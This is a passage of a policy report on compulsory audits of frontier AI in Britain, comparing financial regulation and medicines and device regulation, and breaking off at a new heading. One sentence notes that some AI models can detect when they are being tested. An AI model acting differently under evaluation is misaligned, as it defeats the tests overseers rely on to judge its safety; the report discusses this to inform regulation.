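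At the time of the ruling, Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost of the FSA's measures at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. Firms paid £38.3 billion in redress between January 2011 and December 2019, about 12 times the upper estimate, although later court rulings added to the total.

The mis-selling of payment protection insurance (PPI) is the best British evidence that a principle can catch misconduct that rule-writers missed. A frontier developer under a similar law could not escape responsibility by showing that its model had passed every named test. But most PPI customers who got their money back had to wait until at least 2011, even though the Financial Services Authority had taken over the regulation of insurance sales in January 2005 and Citizens Advice, a consumer charity, had made a formal complaint about PPI that September.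 That delay was tolerable for an overpriced insurance policy, but such a late remedy would be useless if a model had helped someone release a pathogen.

### Checks that came after the crisis

Parliament abolished the FSA in 2013 and divided its work. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now oversees how firms treat customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks whether banks and insurers are financially sound. Together they supervise firms much more closely than the FSA did before the crisis.

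Very few senior bankers faced any personal penalty for the 2008 financial crisis, partly because they could say that a committee had made the decision. Since 2016 each senior manager at a bank has needed a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks regulatory requirements in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament later extended these rules to most other financial firms.

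In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many lost access to their accounts. The PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 in 2023 because he had not made sure that the outside supplier running the new system was ready. Abarca was responsible for checking the supplier's assurances, even though he had not written the faulty software.

In a 2020 evaluation by the PRA, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved how individuals behaved. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because firms have a reason to tell their regulator that its rules work. Regulators have punished few people under the regime, and the government said in 2025 that it wanted to halve its administrative burden.

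Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets a regulator order a skilled person review, in which an independent expert investigates a firm at the firm's expense. The regulator sets the scope and either approves the firm's choice of expert or appoints one itself. Parliament added the power to appoint experts directly after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators typically order a few dozen reviews each year.

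One of the best-known reviews, by the consultancy Promontory, found widespread inappropriate treatment of struggling small businesses at Royal Bank of Scotland. The FCA declined to publish the full report, but the Commons Treasury Committee published it in February 2018. The FCA then concluded that it could not discipline the bank's managers, mainly because lending to businesses was largely outside its remit. An AI law that required audits but gave the regulator no power to act on them could have the same result.

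Since 2014 the Bank of England has regularly run stress tests to check whether the largest lenders could survive a hypothetical recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 8.5 per cent and house prices fell by 28 per cent, and all seven lenders had enough capital to continue. The Bank designs the scenario, so lenders cannot choose an easy one, but passing may not show that a lender would survive a different crisis. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

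**Model risk principles.** In 2023 the PRA told large banks how to manage the models they use for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan. A bank must list its models, rank them by importance and have each one checked by people who did not build it. The principles apply to any technology but deliberately cover matters relevant to AI, as Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, explained in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). The PRA has since discussed with banks' chief risk officers how to validate and monitor AI models whose reasoning is hard to explain.

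**The Consumer Duty.** Since July 2023 a twelfth principle has required firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". It goes further than the old duty of fairness because firms must monitor what happens to their customers. An early sign of its value came from insurance that covers the difference between what a driver paid for a car and what it is worth when a crash destroys it. Insurers were paying out only 6 per cent of premiums in claims. In early 2024, after the FCA asked for proof of fair value, firms with about 80 per cent of the market agreed to stop selling the insurance until they could provide it. Reaching that point with PPI had taken years. One success does not show how well the duty works overall, and without a comparable group of firms outside it, it will be hard to separate the duty's effects from those of competition and interest rates.

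### Clean audits before collapse

Supporters of compulsory AI audits often compare them with company audits, which have a mixed record. PricewaterhouseCoopers gave Northern Rock a clean opinion on its 2006 accounts, months before the run on the bank. The firm also earned more that year from other work for Northern Rock than from the audit. KPMG approved the accounts of HBOS, a much larger bank, in February 2008, and HBOS needed a rescue that autumn.

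The Financial Reporting Council, which oversees auditors, investigated KPMG's audit of HBOS and announced in 2017 that the work had not fallen significantly short of the required standard. This should worry anyone designing an AI audit more than a finding of negligence would have, because a competent auditor can do what the law requires and still leave the public with a false sense of security. The auditor judges whether it was reasonable to assume that the company could stay in business, but does not promise that it will survive.

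The audit of Carillion, a construction and services company that worked on hospitals, schools and prisons, was bad. KPMG audited the company for all 19 years of its existence and earned £29 million from it. KPMG signed off the 2016 accounts in March 2017. Four months later Carillion announced that it would have to write off £845 million on its contracts, and in January 2018 it collapsed with liabilities of nearly £7 billion. In 2022 a tribunal found that KPMG staff had misled the FRC's inspectors about the audit of the 2016 accounts, partly by creating documents after the event. The FRC fined KPMG £21 million in 2023 over its audits of Carillion.

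Shareholders formally approve a company's auditor, but the directors effectively choose it and the company pays. An auditor who annoys the directors risks losing the work. The law now makes large listed companies change auditors at least every 20 years and restricts the other services an auditor can sell them, but the company still pays. An auditor hired by a frontier developer would have the same incentive to avoid displeasing its client.

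Sir John Kingman's official review recommended in December 2018 that a stronger regulator replace the FRC. Successive governments promised to legislate, and Labour included a draft bill in the 2024 King's Speech, but ministers abandoned it in January 2026 to avoid adding to companies' costs. Eight years after Carillion failed, the FRC still lacks most of the new powers Kingman recommended. Known faults in an audit regime can therefore last for years because nobody in government prioritises fixing them.

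Almost nobody proposes to abolish company audits, despite failures such as Carillion. Audits can also deter finance directors from inflating profits, though this does not make the news. Without audits, lenders and investors would have to rely on the company's word, as the public mostly does with frontier AI.

### How financial regulators treat AI

In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026), the Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury of a "wait and see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm. It called for AI-specific stress tests, practical guidance by the end of 2026 on what firms and their senior managers must do, and closer oversight of major AI and cloud suppliers.

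Breeden rejected the criticism in April. She listed years of work, including a regular survey of AI use, and said the Bank was working with AISI on the risks that frontier AI agents could pose to financial stability. The Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber tests and studying whether trading agents might all sell at once and deepen a crash. It had found no sign that firms were yet using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole financial system, though it thought the risks could grow quickly. The Bank was doing more than waiting, but much of its work was research that imposed no new requirements.

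In July the Mills Review for the FCA recommended no AI-specific regulation. According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), it concluded that the existing framework was a strong foundation but that several parts might need to adapt. Its priorities included watching for too much reliance on a few AI suppliers and using AI agents in the FCA's own supervision. In *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*, the law firm Slaughter and May asked whether supervisors could keep pace with the technology. The National Audit Office had expressed much the same concern about principles-based regulation in 2007.

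The FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) describes them as helping firms apply existing rules. David Rundle, a lawyer at the firm BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that they did little to clarify what the regulator expected. His complaint is significant because the Treasury Committee had specifically asked for clarity about senior managers. In November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported.

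Firms may soon learn more from enforcement. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the FCA has detected failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect it to take action. Managers could learn more precisely what counts as reasonable from a few published penalties, but the penalised firms would not have had that guidance beforehand.

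The supplier problem is also growing. The latest survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to a firm (Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). A bank's senior manager is accountable for such a system but may be unable to find out the results of the developer's internal tests.

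### Critical third parties

Parliament created a partial remedy in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. Once the Treasury designates a supplier as a critical third party, the Bank, the PRA and the FCA directly oversee its important services. Their rules set outcomes, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Government announces first CTP designations* (2026), so this regime also combines principles with compulsory scrutiny. Suppliers must cooperate during incidents and document how they manage risks, and regulators can demand skilled person reviews of technology companies much as they do of banks, as Claims Journal (2024) reported.

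The Treasury was slow to designate critical third parties. The rules came into force in January 2025, but the first four designations took effect only on 13 July 2026, three years after the Act became law. They covered the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The regulators are still consulting, until 19 January 2027, on how to recover the cost of oversight (Financial News (2026), *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*).

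None of the companies on the list so far was designated mainly because it develops frontier models. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) notes that the Treasury Committee has said ministers may need to designate particular AI firms as finance relies on them more. Designation would let regulators ask a developer how it would keep a model running for banks during a cyberattack. The oversight covers only the services on which finance depends, so regulators would not be responsible for finding out whether the model could plan a cyberattack.

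The regime is still a useful precedent. It shows that Parliament can give regulators direct authority over a supplier, including one in a large foreign group, without making the supplier obtain a licence or follow a long list of technical rules.

### Which lessons transfer to frontier AI

Several financial checks have a plausible equivalent for frontier developers.

| Check in finance | Possible equivalent for a frontier developer | Main difference |
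|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' responsibility | A named executive answers for each decision to release a model | The FCA can bar a manager from British finance, but a ban would matter less to an executive in California |
| Skilled person review | A regulator chooses the auditor and the questions, and the developer pays | Far fewer people are qualified to do the work |
| Stress test | A regulator invents an emergency, such as the theft of a model, and the developer shows how it would respond | The Bank can use records of past recessions, but there are few records of serious AI accidents |
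| Independent model validation | Staff who did not build a model test it before colleagues may use it | The staff still work for the developer |
| Consumer Duty | The developer monitors harm after release and corrects it | Monitoring finds common harms, but may find a rare disaster only when it happens |

Naming a responsible executive would probably be the easiest of these to adopt. It needs no agreement on how to measure a model's danger, and it gives someone inside the company a personal reason to ask awkward questions before a launch. The executive would need the authority to delay the launch, because otherwise the developer could give the job to someone it was willing to blame.

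Frequent supervision matters even more in AI than in finance. The FSA could have waited three years before its next major review of Northern Rock, and AI's abilities change far too quickly for a gap like that. An AI regulator would need to keep in regular contact with each developer, which should be feasible because there are only about a dozen of them, while the FSA supervised thousands of firms.

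Some of the protections that make principles work in finance do not exist for AI. A bank needs permission to operate, which its regulator can threaten to withdraw. Banks also regularly generate complaints, bad loans and small losses that regulators can learn from before a crisis. When prevention fails, the government can guarantee deposits or nationalise the bank, and firms can pay their customers back. Nobody can do anything comparable after a dangerous open-weight model has spread. Frontier AI therefore needs a larger share of its scrutiny before release than financial products usually do.

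Northern Rock also complicates the case for giving an AI regulator stronger powers. The FSA could demand any information it wanted from the bank, but its staff did not press the bank hard enough. AISI has the opposite problem, since its staff have found serious flaws but cannot insist on seeing a model. A legal right of access would solve that, but the government would still have to keep AISI's best staff and support them when they told a popular company to wait.

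## What medicines and medical device regulation shows

Britain has already moved one industry, medicines, from voluntary safety checks to compulsory ones. From 1964 an expert committee reviewed new medicines before they went on sale, but it had no legal power over their manufacturers. Parliament replaced the voluntary system with licensing in the Medicines Act 1968, when ministers thought the voluntary system was working well.

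### Thalidomide and the Committee on Safety of Drugs

British doctors prescribed thalidomide between 1958 and 1961 as a sedative and for morning sickness. Its sellers marketed it as entirely safe, according to *The health and quality of life of Thalidomide survivors as they age*. If a woman took it early in pregnancy, her baby could have missing or shortened limbs and damage to the eyes, ears and internal organs. The drug harmed about 2,000 babies in Britain, and roughly half of them died within months. No British law had required anyone outside the company to examine the evidence before the drug was sold. Richard Crossman, Labour's health spokesman, complained in 1963 that a manufacturer could sell a drug "however inadequately tested", according to Social Audit.

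*An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* explains that the United States avoided most of the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, doubted that the drug was safe. American law already let her agency keep a new drug off the market while it waited for better evidence. A British official with the same doubts could only have asked the company to reconsider.

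In April 1963 a government advisory group under Lord Cohen recommended an independent committee of experts to advise whether a company had tested a new drug's toxicity well enough to try it on patients, and later whether those trials justified general release (Hansard, 1963). The committee would also collect reports of side effects. Two members of the group dissented because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. Even the majority said the arrangements would work better with legislation, which it called "urgently required" in a passage read to the Commons that May (Hansard, 1963). Ministers went ahead without a law because they expected one to take years.

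The Committee on Safety of Drugs started work in January 1964 under Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh physician. Its members were unpaid doctors, and it had a small full-time staff. According to the Spectator's *Living with Drugs*, the committee's decisions had no legal force, but manufacturers had agreed to submit new products and accept its verdicts, and had so far kept to that agreement.

Almost all official accounts describe compliance as good. Kenneth Robinson, the health minister, told MPs in April 1966 that the industry was cooperating fully (Hansard, 1966). The committee reported that its lack of powers had not hampered it. But these accounts came from the people running the scheme, and outsiders could not easily check them. The committee did not usually name the substances that companies had submitted (Hansard, 1972).

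### Why Parliament replaced a scheme that worked

Lord Kennet gave two reasons for the Medicines Bill when he presented it to the Lords in July 1968. He said that "one or two fringe firms" had made ministers feel that a law would be safer, and that Britain was among the few technically advanced countries without statutory controls, which made it awkward to discuss drug safety with the others. Lord Newton, who had announced the voluntary scheme for the previous Conservative government, said he had not known about the fringe firms, but he still supported the Bill because everyone involved had accepted since 1962 that voluntary vetting could only be temporary (Hansard (1968)).

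The Spectator (1970) opposed replacing the voluntary scheme, which it called "a roaring success", and complained about the "paperchasing humbug" that would follow. The magazine was right to expect more bureaucracy, but even if most companies cooperated, a voluntary scheme would not have protected a patient who took a drug from one that refused.

Robinson argued that four years of voluntary review had improved the Bill by showing how much flexibility the experts needed (Hansard's *Medicines Bill*). The new law required a certificate before a trial in patients, a licence for each product and another for its manufacturer. Ministers had to consult experts before refusing a product on grounds of safety, quality or efficacy, and the company could argue its case before the decision. Licensing began in September 1971.

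*Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, finds that the government kept a cooperative relationship with British manufacturers throughout these legal changes. This is evidence that a legal duty would not make AI developers less open with AISI. However, drug companies had a stronger reason to stay on good terms with the government, because the NHS paid for most of what British doctors prescribed.

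### How the 1960s committee differs from AISI

The 1960s scheme clearly resembles AISI's agreements, but it was closer to licensing because the drug companies had promised much more. They agreed to accept the committee's verdict, whereas AISI gives no verdict and lets the developer decide whether to release each model. The committee also expected to see every new drug, while AISI has not seen some important models, including Claude Mythos 5.1.

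In 1968 the government also treated good access as evidence that it knew enough to write a law, whereas Narayan and Reynolds treat AISI's good access as a reason not to risk one. Kennet said that nobody had doubted it would be right to legislate once the voluntary arrangements had shown they were "on the right tack". Labour's 2024 plan to put AISI's agreements into law, which later lapsed, followed much the same reasoning.

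The precedent is weaker on timing. A drug that the committee reviewed in 1964 was chemically the same in 1968, so officials could learn from a stable product. If Parliament waited until AISI had four years' experience of a particular model, that model would be obsolete.

### What the committee missed

The committee asked doctors to report suspected side effects on yellow cards, and about 1,000 arrived each month in 1964. Bill Inman, who ran the scheme, analysed them with a slide rule and a hand-cranked adding machine. *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos* estimates that doctors reported perhaps 10 per cent of serious reactions and an even smaller share of birth defects. This was a major weakness in a scheme set up because thalidomide had caused birth defects.

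Inman preferred to settle problems privately. When one drug clearly caused jaundice, he persuaded its maker to withdraw it without publicity. Owen Wade, a senior colleague, later argued that publicity would have shown doctors why their reports mattered. AISI faces a similar choice when it finds a flaw. Fixing it privately keeps the developer cooperative, but nobody else learns what to look for.

Primodos, a hormone tablet that doctors used as a pregnancy test, went on sale before the committee existed, so the committee had not reviewed it. In 1967 the paediatrician Isabel Gal published evidence that hormone pregnancy tests might be linked to spina bifida. The first official warning to doctors came in 1975, and Inman privately conceded that the regulator was "defenceless" over the delay. Scientists still dispute whether Primodos caused birth defects, but a urine test could detect pregnancy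 without that risk.

The Medicines Act had been in force for nearly four of those eight years, so a lack of legal power cannot explain the whole delay. The Act gave existing products licences automatically. Roland Moyle, a health minister, said in 1978 that to withdraw a drug, the department would have needed evidence that it was positively dangerous, or something similar. An AI law that applied only to new models would leave the government in a similar position with every model already on sale.

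### A medicine's route to patients today

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) now oversees each stage of a medicine's life. The rules are most exact where regulators know in advance what good practice is.

| Stage | What happens | Detailed rule or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Trial approval | The MHRA and an ethics committee must both agree before the first person takes the drug | Mostly judgement about whether the likely risk is acceptable |
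| Evidence | Trials usually grow from a few dozen people to hundreds or thousands | Detailed rules on consent and records; judgement about how much evidence is enough |
| Marketing authorisation | The MHRA decides whether the company may sell the drug for a stated use | Judgement of benefit against risk |
| Factory inspection | Inspectors check the plant, and a named professional certifies every batch | Mostly detailed rules |
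| Monitoring after sale | The company must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days | Detailed rules on reporting; judgement about what a pattern of reports means |
| Withdrawal | The MHRA can restrict a drug, or suspend or revoke its authorisation | Judgement of benefit against risk, with new evidence |

Robinson explained in 1968 that a drug with serious side effects might deserve a licence if it treated a more dangerous disease, but that the same side effects could rule out an effective drug for a trivial complaint. Regulators could not settle this central judgement with a test score, because it depends on what the drug is for.

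Early-stage approval does not guarantee safety. In 2006 the MHRA allowed the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412 at Northwick Park in London. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had seemed safe in animals. The six volunteers who received it were dosed within minutes of each other, and all suffered organ failure. Regulators now expect researchers to wait after treating the first volunteer in such trials, a simple precaution against dangers nobody has identified. A developer could similarly let one small team use a new model for a week before giving it to thousands of staff.

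The batch certificate would also be useful for AI. In medicines, a named person has to confirm that each batch matches what the regulator approved. A named person at an AI developer could likewise confirm that the model version customers receive matches the approved one.

### Devices and the companies that certify them

Medical devices are regulated more lightly than medicines. They are classed by risk, from Class I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Manufacturers certify most Class I products, such as simple bandages, themselves and register them with the MHRA. For higher classes, they pay an approved body, usually a private company authorised by the MHRA, to assess the product or how it is made. Some supporters of AI audits prefer a similar private system, and medical devices show how such a system can fail.

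Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone it had declared. About 47,000 British women received PIP implants. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system. It announced its visits in advance, and PIP's founder admitted telling staff to hide the evidence. The French regulator uncovered the fraud in March 2010 after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. An official British review later found that the implants were about twice as likely to rupture as others, but found no evidence of a long-term danger to health.

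In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. It had to act only when it had evidence that something was wrong. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have met its written duties and still missed a simple fraud that a surprise visit or a comparison with silicone purchases might have exposed. An AI auditor would need the right to make similar checks, such as comparing a developer's computing bills with the training runs it had declared.

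Surgeons used pelvic mesh, a net of plastic fibres, to treat incontinence and prolapse, often after childbirth. It helped many women, but others suffered chronic pain or had mesh cut into nearby organs. Manufacturers could often get a new mesh approved by showing that it resembled one already on sale. In a 2017 study of 61 mesh devices for prolapse in the United States, Carl Heneghan and colleagues found that the approvals ultimately rested on similarity to two products from 1985 and 1996. They found no new clinical trial data at the time of approval. An AI regulator that measured only what had changed since a model's last update would also risk approving models because they resembled earlier ones, without new evidence that they were safe.

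Baroness Cumberlege's official review, *First Do No Harm* (2020), examined mesh, Primodos and the epilepsy drug sodium valproate. It found the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". Nobody could say how many women had received mesh or how many it had harmed, and many patients said doctors had dismissed their pain. The review called for a database of implants and a patient safety commissioner. The government appointed Henrietta Hughes to that post in 2022.

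Surgical mesh injured patients one at a time over many years, in hospitals that kept records, and the healthcare system still failed to detect the pattern. A frontier developer's customers may never learn that a model contributed to their loss. Fraud victims rarely know which model wrote the email that deceived them, so they could not report the model.

### Delays, vaccines and rare side effects

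Industry complained about the cost of licensing from early on. By 1981 companies were saying that detailed requirements had driven drug trials abroad, and Gerard Vaughan, a health minister, told MPs that licence applications also showed an increase in foreign testing (Hansard (1981)). The government responded that year by letting many trials start if officials did not object within 35 days. Hartley and Maynard (1982) measured some of the Act's costs and even discussed a return to voluntary approval. The drug industry had founded their publisher, the Office of Health Economics, but the increase in foreign testing did harm a country that wanted research jobs.

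Delays also came from poor staffing. *Study of Control of Medicines* (1987), a review of the licensing body, found that civil service pay made it hard to recruit experienced doctors and pharmacists, and that recruits left for industry once trained. The industry's trade association said its members would pay higher fees, presumably because a late licence cost them more. In 1989 the government created a new agency, which came to rely on those fees. A levy on developers could likewise help AISI pay its specialists more.

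The problem returned after the pandemic. The MHRA lost many experienced staff, fell badly behind on applications for clinical trials, and did not clear that backlog until September 2023. Some applications for generic medicines waited much longer. A frontier model might be out of date by the time a regulator with a similar backlog reviewed it, so an AI law should set a deadline for reviews and provide enough staff to meet it.

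The Covid-19 vaccines showed that careful review can be quick. The MHRA normally waits for a complete application, but in a rolling review it examines each set of results as it arrives, so little work remains when the last trial ends. It used this process to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. AISI could review a frontier model in the same way if the developer gave it early versions during training. However, the vaccine review was also quick because the national need was urgent and staff put other work aside, and a regulator could not give every model launch that priority.

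The trials were still too small to reveal a very rare harm. The early analysis of the AstraZeneca trials included about 12,000 people who had received the vaccine. Even if none of them had developed a particular side effect, its true rate could have been as high as one in 4,000, by the same formula that applies when repeated runs of an AI test show no failures. By the end of March 2021, the MHRA had received 79 reports of unusual blood clots after about 20 million doses, or about four per million doses. Officials then advised giving people under 30 a different vaccine where possible. No trial of realistic size would have found the problem, but doctors who were looking for side effects found it within months.

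*Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* describes how British regulators mark new medicines with a black triangle to encourage reports of side effects, and how companies have a legal duty to pass these reports on. Even so, a 2006 review of 37 studies in 12 countries by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found that a median of 94 per cent of side effects went unreported. Some side effects take decades to find. In 2023 the MHRA withdrew cough medicines containing pholcodine, which British chemists had sold since the 1950s, because people who had taken pholcodine were more likely to have a severe allergic reaction to muscle relaxants during surgery.

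### Relying on foreign regulators

Since January 2024 the MHRA has been able to use medicine approvals from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, so it does not have to repeat every review from the beginning. A company sends the MHRA the foreign regulator's assessment with its application. The MHRA aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in others, and it can still refuse. Great Britain also accepts many medical devices that carry the European Union's CE mark.

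Relying on foreign approvals frees scarce experts to review drugs that nobody else has examined. It also exposes British patients to other countries' mistakes. European rules, for example, allowed PIP breast implants into Britain because a German company had certified them. A regulator should therefore be able to see the foreign evidence as well as the decision.

For frontier AI, the obvious foreign body for Britain to rely on is the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already works with AISI. But a foreign drug approval comes with a long written assessment against criteria that Britain largely shares, whereas no government has yet agreed what standards a frontier model must meet before release. If American officials said a model had passed, AISI would need to know which tests they had used, which safeguards were in place, and whether anyone had looked for the dangers that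 worry Britain most.

### AI Airlock and the national commission

The MHRA is already testing how well medical device law fits language models. In AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, it works with developers of medical AI to identify where the current rules cause problems. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and included seven products chosen from 51 applications.

One was TORTUS, which listens to a consultation and writes the doctor's notes. Its maker had certified it as a Class I device on the basis that it records what people say and does not diagnose. Testers detected output outside this certified purpose in about 39 per cent of real notes without active guardrails and 20 per cent with them, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

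The trial also showed the limits of testing before release. One guardrail, meant to stop users manipulating the system, worked well in simulation but made no significant difference in clinics, because real doctors were not trying to manipulate it. TORTUS scored 0.989 for precision in real use, and experts at the workshops warned that such reliability could lead doctors to check its work less carefully. Human checks may therefore catch far fewer errors after a year than in the first month.

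Some of the developers said a third party's frontier model could change their product's behaviour in ways that were hard to trace to a particular update. The MHRA can demand better monitoring from a medical device's maker, but the maker may not know what changed in the underlying model. Since June 2025, device makers have had stricter duties to monitor their products after sale. These duties do not apply to a frontier developer that only supplies the model.

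MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which is not official policy, identifies a problem with classifying software as a medical device by its intended purpose. The manufacturer sets that purpose through its labels, instructions and advertising, so a general chatbot can answer millions of questions about symptoms without being a medical device, provided that its developer does not sell it for medical use. Nobody checks the intended purpose of a Class I device before it goes on sale. Participants thought that the software's actual behaviour should decide whether it is a medical device, and that a disclaimer should not be enough to exempt it. They also worried that strict safeguards on regulated health products would send patients to general chatbots that had none.

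The MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Of the 761 respondents to its call for evidence, 73 per cent did not think the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so the figure is weak evidence of general opinion, but many of them had to use the rules.

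The commission, with Hughes as deputy chair, reported on 10 September 2026. It recommended staged authorisation, which it compared to L-plates for learner drivers. A new product would start under close supervision and be used more widely if it performed well. According to HTN, the first users might be healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI. The commission also wanted continuous monitoring, public information about the safety of individual products, and stronger enforcement powers (MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026)). Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who led its work on technology, said regulators "can't rely on a single point of approval" for generative AI.

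On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations (MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026)). The same day the MHRA opened applications for a third phase of AI Airlock, which will focus on monitoring products after sale (Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026)). Ministers have thus accepted gradual permission and stronger powers for medical AI, but have resisted compulsory testing of the frontier models that some of it depends on. Medical AI is easier to regulate because the MHRA already has legal powers over its makers and the NHS is its main customer. When the commission reported, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, a research charity, said the MHRA's role was important but the real test would be whether the NHS could introduce and monitor AI safely on the scale required.

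### A stated use and a measurable endpoint

Frontier models differ from medicines at the central step of regulation, the decision to authorise, though people who want compulsory tests, including Blaise Metreweli, often compare the two. A company seeks approval to sell a drug for a stated use, such as lowering the risk of a stroke in people with high blood pressure, so a trial can count strokes in patients who took the drug and patients who did not. A frontier model has no single use and no equivalent of the stroke count. It might help a hospital repair its software and also help a criminal attack it, and a regulator has no common unit for weighing the benefit against the harm.

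Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug for a use that the MHRA has not approved, as they often do for children. The doctor then takes responsibility for the patient, whose history they know. A general-purpose model, by contrast, has no approved use, and most people use one without professional supervision.

Medicines also differ from AI models in who bears the risk. A patient can read about side effects and decide whether to accept them, but the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model. Drugs can fail unexpectedly outside trials, but some models, unlike drugs, can detect that they are being tested.

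A regulator can avoid part of this problem by judging specific dangers rather than overall benefits. A model's ability to break into a defended network unaided is as measurable as many medical endpoints. The earliest stage of drug approval is a better guide here than the last, because a developer does not have to prove that a drug works before the first human trial. The regulator decides whether the next step is safe enough, given the results of the previous one. An AI regulator could do the same at hold points like those in nuclear licensing.

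Staged release works only if someone can withdraw the model. A developer of a closed model can limit its first users and switch it off if they report problems. An open-weight developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded, so it would have to complete every stage of testing before the first download.

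## Whether Britain could enforce audits on foreign developers

The MHRA can keep a foreign medicine from British patients because someone has to import it and a pharmacist has to dispense it. But people use frontier models over the internet, and a model's developer may have no staff in Britain. Jonathan Reynolds argues against compulsory testing largely on the basis of where these developers are located.

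### Reynolds's argument

On 6 December Reynolds said it was "not as easy" as "pass a law and these risks will go away" (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He fears that a British law would leave the country without access to the newest models and would not slow their development, because the United States and China build most of them and are competing for power. According to Constantin, Reynolds thinks that proposing rules with nobody to regulate is as bad as having all the players and no rules.

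Reynolds is right that a British audit would not stop an American or Chinese company from training its next model. But an audit can be useful without slowing development. A hospital, for instance, could use one to check whether a model's safeguards work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most developers of the most advanced models are outside Britain's jurisdiction, but still recommended legislation. Britain also has some developers to regulate, since Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all have offices in London and paying customers across the country.

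His fear of losing access is more serious. British organisations increasingly get AI through software subscriptions and cloud services, as Business Quarter points out, so a rule that kept out one developer's model could affect products in many industries. Security teams would also suffer. Smith gives the example of researchers who used OpenAI's tools in October to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. If a British rule held back the next such tool for two months, criminals elsewhere might use it while British defenders waited.

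### How often developers delay British releases

The best evidence on this risk comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that, compared with the United States, the companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. These percentages combine late releases with models that never arrived, so they do not show how long British users waited. They also count a small update the same as a new flagship model.

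The researchers identified 68 delays and non-releases, which suggests they counted a model twice if it was late in both markets. They tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially where a company had trained a model on personal data. The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but its duties on general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and nobody could yet enforce them.

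The researchers had to infer these causes from public sources, which often means relying on what companies choose to say. In July 2024, for example, Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation for its decision to withhold its next multimodal models from the EU. Such a statement may well be true, but it is also lobbying, and a company would rather blame a regulator than admit that its product needs more work.

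Developers delayed more releases in the EU than in Britain, even though the two have similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, a British regulator would reduce delays from an audit law by publishing clear requirements early and answering developers' questions quickly.

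Smith cites the 7 per cent figure as evidence that regulatory friction already delays British access. But the same study found that Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, although European software developers could build on it from the start. Meta delayed or withheld about 15 per cent of its releases in Britain, so the average for the other three companies was lower than 7 per cent. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in Britain or the EU.

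John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take the risk of such delays into account. Britain has never required audits of frontier AI models, so the study cannot show how developers would respond to one. They might find an audit with a fixed deadline easier to plan for than an open-ended dispute over personal data, but they might also object to it more strongly, because an auditor would see commercial secrets that a data protection regulator rarely needs.

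### American controls on foreign access

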